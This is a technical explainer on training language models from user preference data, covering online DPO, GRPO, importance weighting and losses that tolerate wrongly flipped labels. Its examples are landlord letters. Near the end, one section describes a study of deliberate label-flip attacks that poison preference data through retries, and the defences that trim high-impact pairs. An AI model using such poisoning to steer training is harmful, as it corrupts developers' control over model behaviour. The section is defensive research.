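### One prompt, five letters

Suppose the current model answers the tenant's request for a letter about her boiler five times, with these imaginary scores.

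| Letter | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Firm, gives the landlord 14 days | 2.0 |
| B | Firm, no deadline | 1.2 |
| C | Friendly, gives the landlord 14 days | 0.9 |
| D | Friendly, no deadline | 0.1 |
| E | Advice about boilers instead of a letter | −2.0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the share of people who should prefer the higher-scoring letter.

| Pair | Gap | Predicted agreement | What the pair contrasts |
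|---|---|---|---|
| A over E | 4.0 | 98% | Writing a letter or not |
| A over D | 1.9 | 87% | Tone and deadline together |
| A over B | 0.8 | 69% | Deadline only |
| B over C | 0.3 | 57% | A firm tone against a deadline |

Pairing the best letter with the worst gives the label least likely to be wrong, but the model already writes a letter four times out of five. Preferring A over B targets the deadline, but almost a third of people would disagree with that label. Training on pairs of very similar responses can also lower the probability of the chosen response.

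Researchers have not settled which gap is best. Pan and colleagues cite two studies in which larger gaps helped and two in which moderate gaps did. In their own experiment, the chosen response mattered most, so the developer should keep A as the chosen response and can try both D and E as the rejected one.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, paired the best response with the worst for chat prompts. For mathematics, where a program checked the answers, they paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. They skipped roughly half of the mathematics prompts because the solutions were all right or all wrong.

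### How many samples to draw

More samples widen the gap between the best and worst scores, but with diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two samples, 2.8 with eight and 4.7 with 64.

The extra samples help only if the developer uses them to find better responses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries. Splitting the samples into pairs gave the trained model a win rate against reference summaries of 68.5% with eight samples per prompt and 68.8% with 64. Running a tournament among the 64, in which the winner of each pair met another winner, raised the win rate to 71.1%.

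### Who labels the samples

People can judge the new responses directly, but every round needs new judgements. A language model judge is faster, though its preferences may differ from those of the product's users. A reward model can apply users' past judgements to new responses, but it also goes out of date. One that Nie and colleagues trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the latest batch from that period, but on only 57.2% of the next batch, from October. Adding the October comparisons to its training data raised its agreement on the October batch to 72.1%.

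The cheapest labeller is the model itself, through its DPO-implied reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues named their version of this method DICE. In each round the current model writes 16 responses per prompt, and DICE scores them by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{previous}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

where $\pi_{\text{previous}}$ is the model before the last round and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so the researchers set $\alpha$ to bring the average difference close to zero. They also filled half of each training set with old pairs, to limit the damage from wrong labels.

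The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two further rounds. The Zephyr model started at 12.7% and the Llama-3 model at 18.2%.

| Source of preferences | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pairs again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| The model as judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

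Much of DICE's lead came from the length penalty. Without it, Zephyr scored 15.9% in the first round, about the same as with the model as judge. The judge also gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, which may be too coarse to separate good responses.

In a test on 500 pairs, the DPO-implied reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. But the test pairs came from DICE's training set, which the DPO-implied reward had helped to select for large reward gaps. This probably made the pairs easier for it to rank. The researchers saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. Without new information from users, the model can only reinforce what it has already learned, including its mistakes.

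### How often to resample

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how far sampling can lag behind training. They used one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate responses and trained a second copy on them, varying how many training steps passed before the second copy's weights were copied to the first. In the "never" condition, the starting model generated all the responses. Because the two copies started out identical, there was no initial shift, and the comparison isolates the shift that develops gradually during training.

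The chat prompts came from WildChat, and a reward model scored the responses. GPT-4o judged both chat tests in the table.

| Writer updated | Math500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Never | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
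| Every 5 steps | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Every step, with GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

On mathematics tasks, updating the model that generates responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, so developers can generate thousands of responses in parallel while training continues. Chat tasks were more sensitive to delay. A lag of 10 steps made little difference on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points, although there was almost no drop when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge. The acceptable lag depends on the training settings, since a higher learning rate changes the model more in the same number of steps.

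Training on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics prompts together raised it to 57.3%. Developers who sample only from chat logs should therefore add prompts for other skills the model needs to keep. Frequent resampling on mathematics also made the model's word choices much less varied. This can leave fewer useful pairs, because identical responses provide nothing to compare.

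### Online DPO and GRPO

Online DPO would train on two of the five landlord letters and discard the other three. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, uses all five. It compares each score with the group's average, here 0.44, so the letters receive

$$A:+1.56\qquad B:+0.76\qquad C:+0.46\qquad D:-0.34\qquad E:-2.44$$

Training makes letters with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, in proportion to the value.

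Nie and colleagues began with online DPO and later switched to GRPO. In a live test with the same starting checkpoint and training data, the GRPO model scored 1.52% higher on engagement breadth. They suggest that the scores of all the responses carry more information than a single pair. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found no such benefit from training with DPO on every pairing of a correct and a wrong solution. However, those solutions were only marked right or wrong, so extra ones added less information than they would have with graded scores.

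Online DPO did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, so neither method is clearly better overall. Nie and colleagues consider several design choices more important than the loss. They still use ordinary DPO before reinforcement learning, as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems.

### Measuring how stale a log is

Logged responses are on-policy only until the model's next update. The number of updates since each response, or how much they changed the model, is therefore a better measure of staleness than the log's age in days. A three-month-old log is still on-policy if the developer has not changed the model, while yesterday's responses may come from a model several versions old.

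One measure uses the average log-probability per token, $\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The developer has the current model answer a sample of logged prompts, then calculates

$$\text{staleness}=\text{average }\ell(\text{new samples})-\text{average }\ell(\text{logged responses})$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 for the new samples and −0.9 for the logged ones, the staleness is 0.3, and a typical logged token is about 26% less probable than a token the model would write now. The new samples need the same temperature and selection steps as the logged ones, since lowering the temperature alone produces text that the model rates as more probable.

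If the log contains each response's original log-probability, the developer can estimate the KL divergence between the old model and the current one without new samples. The estimate is the average fall in the log-probability of whole responses since they were sampled.

### Giving more weight to likely pairs

Sometimes resampling is impossible, for example because the developer has no reward model good enough to label new responses. The developer can then give more weight to stored pairs that the current model might have written. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derived such a weight by imagining that the current model keeps writing pairs at random, and that the developer keeps only those already in the dataset. Each pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, which gives the loss

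$$\mathcal L_{\text{WPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't reduce the loss simply by making a pair less likely.

In this form the weights vary far too much. Suppose the log-probabilities of the two letters in one pair add up to −156 (−80 and −76), and those in another pair add up to −166. The second pair's weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a few pairs would dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token. If each letter has 100 tokens, the weights become 0.21 and 0.19.

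One more correction is necessary because models are less certain about some prompts than others. A model's own stories can get low weights merely because many next words were possible. The final version compares each token's probability with the average probability of a token sampled at the same point:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

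Here $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The model's own samples now have weights near 1, so a log's average weight can also indicate how stale the log is.

The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results. The mixed data came from six responses per prompt, five from the model itself and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as judge.

| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, stored pairs | 20.6% | 24.4% |
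| Llama-3, stored pairs | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral, mixed pairs | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3, mixed pairs | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Weighting helped in every case, but plain DPO on mixed pairs did much better than WPO on stored pairs. The mixed data also had GPT-4 Turbo's responses and labels, so new samples were not the only reason for the difference. Weighting also raised KTO's result on Mistral from 14.9% to 21.1%, which is useful for logs that have only single labels. Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as using both responses, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. A rewrite by another model can therefore be a reasonable chosen response if the current model could have written the rejected one.

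*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO is not a true correction for off-policy data. A true correction would weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose both models write friendly letters 80% of the time and firm ones 20%. The logged letters are then on-policy, so they should all have equal weight. WPO's original formula gives friendly letters four times the weight of firm ones, although they are already four times as common.

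The ratio requires the original log-probabilities, which public datasets made from many models' responses rarely include. For whole responses, it can also vary as widely as WPO's original weights. WPO is a workable approximation when the log-probabilities are missing, but no weighting can add a good letter that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Sampling once and keeping the best

If the developer can sample before training but not during it, rejection sampling can make better use of the samples. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use it in a method named RSO to imitate the optimal policy from the DPO derivation. Samples from the starting model will follow that policy if the developer keeps each one with probability

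$$P(\text{keep }y)=\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses still in the pool. For the five landlord letters, the chances on the first pass are as follows.

| Letter | Score | Kept, $\beta=0.5$ | Kept, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1.2 | 20% | 85% |
| C | 0.9 | 11% | 80% |
| D | 0.1 | 2% | 68% |
| E | −2.0 | 0.03% | 45% |

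With a small $\beta$, selection relies heavily on the reward model and discards most of the samples, while a large $\beta$ keeps almost all of them. The researchers drew 64 responses per prompt, kept eight, and used the reward model to label pairs of these. Of the four values of $\beta$ they tried, 0.5 worked best. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a language model.

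| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary samples from the starting model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Samples kept by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

In dialogue, nearly all the gain came from using the starting model's own responses with the reward model's labels. Human raters saw a larger benefit from RSO's selection of responses. When they compared summaries from the three models, they picked RSO's as the best 48% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on stored data and 10% for the one trained on ordinary samples.

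RSO does not work on an ordinary chat log, because one or two responses per prompt leave almost nothing to select from. It needs a large pool of responses to each prompt, sampled from a known model, and a reward model reliable enough to select among them.

### Updating the model within hours

A company with enough traffic can have users label the current model's responses directly. Cursor does this with its autocomplete model. DPO doesn't fit, because users see one suggestion at a time and there are no pairs. Training instead uses a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the model to raise its average reward $J$:

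$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$R$ is the reward for the user's reaction. The average must be over suggestions from the model being trained, so the samples are out of date after every update, as Jackson and colleagues explain. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

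By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its larger coding model. In each cycle of about five hours, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before release. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising some behaviours, but they did not publish a comparison with slower updates.

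Even with on-policy data, Jackson and colleagues found the rewards so noisy that training needed large batches, which would be hard to collect from a small product in a few hours. Longer tasks will also slow the cycle. Users now usually react within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works in the background may get feedback only every few hours. They expect that feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

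## Filtering pairs and allowing for wrong labels

Large batches average out random errors, but few products have Cursor's traffic. A developer with less data can remove the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, or train with a loss that allows for some wrong labels. Filtering first makes sense because these losses work best when the remaining errors are random.

### Filters that don't judge quality

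Privacy and safety checks come first, because nobody should read or train on conversations that the developer has no right to use. A strict privacy filter would remove most landlord letters, because they contain names and addresses. Replacing these details with placeholders keeps the pairs usable. A safety filter that drops every harmful request also drops good refusals of those requests. Nie and colleagues make up for this by including separate safety pairs in their DPO data.

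The next filters limit repetition. Nie and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and thin out clusters of near-identical prompts. They also ensure that at least 10% of the samples come from the start of a conversation. Removing duplicates from retry data also removes the repeated comparisons that allow a majority to outvote wrong labels, so the developer should count the votes before thinning out the prompts.

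A cap on pairs per user stops a few people from dominating the dataset, but it can discard the most experienced users' judgements. Lowering the weight of heavy users' pairs avoids this loss. If the limit is 10 pairs and someone supplies 100, each pair gets a weight of 0.1, and the dataset keeps all 100 prompts.

The developer then has to decide whether the feedback applies to other users. An automatic check like the one in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' paper removes personal wishes, but it may also remove common wishes that people rarely put into words. For example, most tenants might want a deadline in their letter without thinking to ask for one.

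### Agreement between labels

A retry is weak evidence alone, but a second signal can support or contradict it. Suppose 65% of retry labels are right and a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 45.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 10.5%. Keeping only the pairs where they agree leaves 56% of the data, and

$$P(\text{label right}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{0.455}{0.455+0.105}\approx0.81$$

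Filtering lowers the flip rate $\varepsilon$ from 0.35 to 0.19. Since flipped labels multiply the amount of data needed by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the original 1,000 pairs are worth about 90 clean ones, while the 560 that remain after filtering are worth about 220. Much of this gain comes from the reward model, whose labels alone would make the original 1,000 pairs worth 160 clean ones.

The filter also discards many correct labels. The retry label was right in 195 of the 440 pairs it removes. If both signals favour longer letters, their errors are not independent, and agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

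Agreement between annotators is expensive to establish, because several people have to read each pair. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, it brought little benefit in training, where one random label per pair worked about as well, but it mattered far more in testing. On unanimous test pairs, the reward model that scores each response separately was about four points more accurate after training. On test pairs with one random label, training seemed to have almost no effect, with accuracy at 59.0% before and between 58.9% and 60.2% afterwards.

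Wrong test labels make progress harder to detect because they multiply every difference in accuracy by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.35, a real gain of 4 points looks like 1.2 points. A developer with a small annotation budget should therefore spend it on the test set first.

Requiring agreement also removes pairs on which people really differ, so the remaining data makes preferences look more uniform than they are. Nie and colleagues still required agreement for teaching the model when to add an image to a conversation, because they considered those decisions especially subjective.

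### The reward model's margin

A reward model also estimates how much better one response is. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 gave almost equal scores to both responses in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. The label on such a pair is little better than random. Requiring a minimum gap in score removes these pairs, but it can also remove a lot of data. To prepare a clean dataset for an experiment in *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) dropped UltraFeedback pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less, which reduced the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400.

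A minimum gap also removes fine distinctions. It would keep a pair contrasting a letter with general advice about boilers, but might drop one that differs only in the deadline. Nath and colleagues keep near-ties but train on them differently. If both responses score at least 7 out of 10, their method trains the model to imitate the chosen one without using the comparison. If both score below 4, it only makes the rejected one less likely.

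The best pairs to send to a human reviewer are those where the reward model scores the response marked rejected much higher than the one marked chosen. The user may have pressed retry on a whim, or the reward model may be wrong about this kind of response. If the developer drops all such pairs, the language model can't learn anything from users that contradicts the reward model.

### Length, style and prompts

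Nie and colleagues drop comparisons whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis. They also track how often surface features, including stock phrases such as "I feel like", appear in the chosen and rejected responses, because DPO would learn any difference.

Sometimes the user cared about length itself, and a filter of this kind would remove the request for a shorter letter. An alternative is to balance the data so that longer and shorter letters are chosen equally often. If the longer letter is chosen in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300, this means dropping 400 of the 700 at random. DPO can then no longer lower its loss simply by favouring length. However, balancing also hides any real preference users have for longer letters. It leaves other clues in place too, and matching lengths barely changed the results of Wang, Chen and colleagues' safety experiments.

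When the developer samples new responses, the last filter selects prompts by the spread of their responses' scores. A small spread may mean that the model answers the prompt well every time or that it fails every time. If all five answers to a tenant's question cite the same non-existent law, they may get similar scores, and the filter would drop a prompt on which the model needs help. Such prompts need a better answer from a person or a stronger model. A large spread can also be misleading if it comes from erratic scoring.

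### Estimating the flip rate

Some wrong labels will get through, and several of the losses below need an estimate of how many. To get one, the developer can draw a random sample of the filtered pairs, hide the labels, shuffle the order of the responses and ask reviewers to choose. Suppose the reviewers disagree with the stored label on 120 of 400 pairs. The disagreement rate $d$ is 0.30, with a 95% interval of

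$$0.30\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{400}}\approx0.30\pm0.045$$

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share $\delta$ of pairs, independently of the users, the two labels disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d=\varepsilon(1-\delta)+(1-\varepsilon)\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{d-\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

To measure $\delta$, two reviewers can label the same pairs. They should disagree on a fraction $2\delta(1-\delta)$ of them, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies that $\delta=0.10$. The flip rate is then $0.20/0.80=0.25$, with an interval from about 0.19 to 0.31. This interval is somewhat too narrow because $\delta$ is also an estimate.

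Reviewers can judge which draft of a letter suits a typical tenant, but they don't know which one a particular tenant preferred. To measure label errors about users' own preferences, the developer can show both drafts side by side to a small random share of people who have just retried and ask which they prefer.

The sample can also show whether the flip rate varies. Suppose the letter marked chosen is longer in 200 of the pairs and shorter in the other 200, and reviewers reject 80 labels in the first group and 40 in the second. The disagreement rates are 40% and 20%, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A single flip rate of 0.25 would be wrong for both groups, whose corrected flip rates are about 0.38 and 0.13.

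### Conservative DPO

Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain. Eric Mitchell, one of its inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. This version assumes that a label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and averages the losses for the two possible orders:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

At a margin $m$ of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the ordinary loss is 0.313 and the conservative loss is 0.513. The weight on the gradient changes from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero when the model's confidence in the label, $\sigma(m)$, equals $1-\varepsilon$. Here that happens at

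$$m=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln4\approx1.39$$

Beyond this point, training pulls the margin back. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point for a pair with a single label.

Each pair can also have its own confidence $\hat p$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls these soft labels and suggests estimating them from several people's votes or from a model's scores. For user feedback, the developer could set them by relabelling samples of each kind of event. Training on a pair would stop at a margin of 0.62 if 65% of labels from ordinary retries are right, and at 2.20 if labels are 90% right when a user opened both drafts and copied one.

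The same paper points out that conservative DPO pushes the margin towards zero when confidence in a label is 50%, even if other pairs give good evidence that one response is better. The paper's own method multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p-1$, so a pair with 50% confidence has no effect. In a toy problem with 100 possible responses, conservative DPO copied the training data so closely that its most likely response was poor, while ordinary DPO and the new method favoured better responses.

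Conservative DPO also doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. Suppose 90% of users prefer letter A to letter B and the flip rate is 0.2. The dataset then shows 74% support for A. With many such labels, ordinary DPO settles at 74%, but conservative DPO settles at

$$0.8\times0.74+0.2\times0.26\approx0.64$$

The model still prefers the right letter, but its preference is weaker than the one in the noisy data and much weaker than that of users. The method mainly helps by preventing overconfidence when each pair has only one label.

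### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that does undo the effect, at least on average. It subtracts the loss for the reversed order instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, this gives −0.020. If the label is wrong, the same two responses have a margin of −1 and the loss is 1.647. The average over right and wrong labels is

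$$0.8\times(-0.020)+0.2\times1.647\approx0.313$$

which is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct label. The same holds for every margin and every flip rate below 0.5. With enough data, robust DPO therefore recovers the full 90% preference for letter A.

Chowdhury and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The proof assumes a simplified model, responses that cover its features well and a known flip rate. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the number of pairs needed is multiplied by the same factor as before, about 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

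The correction increases the gradient weight on every pair, whether its label is right or wrong, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The weight is $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 it never drops below 0.33, however wide the margin $m$. If a pair has one label and nothing in the data contradicts it, the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Robust DPO therefore needs many overlapping comparisons and can overfit badly without them.

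### IPO and Dr. DPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not use the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Training therefore moves the margin on every pair towards 0.5 and no further, even when each pair has only one label. Contradictory labels pull the margin in opposite directions, so it settles at 0.24 when 74% of labels favour letter A. IPO prevents margins from growing without limit, but it contains no estimate of the flip rate.

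Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't need one either. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model finds surprising. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method discriminates between pairs, and the average runs over the pairs in the data. Suppose one pair has a log-likelihood $\log\sigma(m)$ of −0.1 and another, with a flipped label, has −1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, their weights are about 2 and 0, so training ignores the flipped pair. With the default of $\beta'=1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

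The name stands for "distributionally robustifying", and Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, but the formula gives extra weight to the pairs that the model already fits best. That helps if the labels it fits poorly are errors. But the model can also fit a correct label poorly, for example when a minority of tenants want something unusual. With $\beta'=1$ and many labels for the same two letters, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's preference a probability of 1, even if the vote was 62% to 38%.

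### A separate flip probability for each pair

Some labels are easier to get wrong than others. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and use it in the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{flip}}=-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of seeing the stored label, either because it is correct or because the correct label was flipped. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO-implied rewards. If $\varepsilon_x$ rises above 0.5, training reverses the label.

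Because the developer has no list of flipped pairs to train this predictor on, Xu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. They train the language model briefly, use its judgements to fit the predictor, and then update the two in turn. This only works if the early judgements are mostly right. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the team fitted the predictor properly at the start, and 77% to 85% when it skipped that step.

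The losses differ most in how they treat a label that contradicts the model. The table gives their gradient weights for a flip rate of 0.2. Dr. DPO doesn't use the flip rate, so the table gives its relative weight with $\beta'=1$, before dividing by the average over the data.

| Margin | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Dr. DPO | Separate flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
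| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −2, the model strongly prefers the response marked rejected. Robust DPO makes the largest update to reverse this preference, while Dr. DPO and the method with separate flip probabilities largely leave it in place. Robust DPO is therefore better when the model is still poor and the label errors are random, and the other two are better when the model already ranks most pairs correctly.

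### Results with random flips

Researchers usually test these losses by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews, used a sentiment classifier to decide which continuation was more positive, and flipped 40% of the resulting labels. After 1,000 training steps on these noisy labels, robust DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99 out of 1, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. On the same noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

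The same correction also works for a separate reward model. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the average score was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust one. Developers who train a reward model on retries and use it to label fresh responses can therefore correct for wrong labels when they train the reward model.

The researchers then tested robust DPO on a public set of conversations from Anthropic without adding any flips. They tried four assumed flip rates, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

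Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's conversations with different shares of the labels flipped. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the DPO-implied reward ranks correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
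|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best throughout, but its win rates call for some caution because, oddly, flipping 40% of the labels raised the win rate by five points while lowering accuracy by seven. IPO was usually more accurate than DPO, but its win rate without added flips was only 50.8%. Wu and colleagues also found that a smaller $\beta$ did not make ordinary DPO robust to flipped labels in the film review task.

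Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.4 points here. The effect can be much larger on other data. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a 10% increase in flips lowered the win rate by 30%.

### Results when flips depend on the responses

Random label flips are easier to handle than flips that depend on the responses. Xu and colleagues also reversed labels according to features of the responses, such as length, and trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. They measured accuracy on clean labels and the win rate against the model before DPO.

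| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| Separate flip probabilities | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, and its accuracy fell below chance. Estimating separate flip probabilities kept accuracy almost unchanged. It also gave the best results with Llama-3.1-8B, reaching 78.9% accuracy and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

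However, the test favoured this method, because a logistic model decided which labels to flip and the method fits a model of the same kind. The researchers made the task harder by letting the predictor use only length, but the flips still followed a fixed rule, and people are less predictable. Without added flips, the method's win rate was 66.9%, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%, so its advantage on real labelling errors is much less certain.

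The win rates also varied less than the accuracies. After 40% of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO was barely better than chance at ranking pairs, but its answers still beat those of the starting model 64.4% of the time. On a dataset with much larger differences between chosen and rejected responses, its win rate fell from 87.0% to 26.9%, so a developer can't assume that wrong labels will do equal damage to every dataset.

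### Deliberate flips

Anyone can press retry, so someone who wants to influence a chatbot can supply false preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) studies an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. Reversing a few carefully chosen labels can do more damage than reversing the same number at random.

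Their defence relies on a property of simplified models that score each response with a weighted sum of its features. Reversing a label always shifts that pair's gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the model's current weights. The length of this shift gives each pair an impact score:

$$s_i=\beta\,\big\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\big\rVert$$

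where $\psi$ is the list of features. The score is the same for either label, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. If an attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, a method named Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on three public datasets. Trim-K helped most when the attacker had flipped high-impact pairs, and Soft-Trim-K preserved more of the useful data. Most of the work concerns the simplified models, with only preliminary experiments on small, more flexible ones. Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the average gradient under Trim-K. But the simplest version of this limit is higher than the one for DPO without any defence, because it also includes the useful information that trimming removes, so the proof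 doesn't establish that trimming is better.

Trimming may discard the most informative pairs, since the pairs with the highest impact are those whose responses differ most. Limiting the number of pairs per user helps to keep $K$ small. If each account can supply at most 10 pairs, an attacker with 20 accounts controls at most 200 labels.

### Errors that no loss can repair

Consistently biased labels are the hardest problem. Suppose everyone agrees which of two letters is better, but 90% of the labels are right when the better letter is longer and only 40% when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average flip rate is 0.35. Given enough labels, each loss with that rate learns what the table shows for pairs where the better letter is shorter.

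| Loss | Learned preference for the better letter | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40% | −0.41 |
| Conservative DPO | 47% | −0.12 |
| Robust DPO | 17% | −1.61 |

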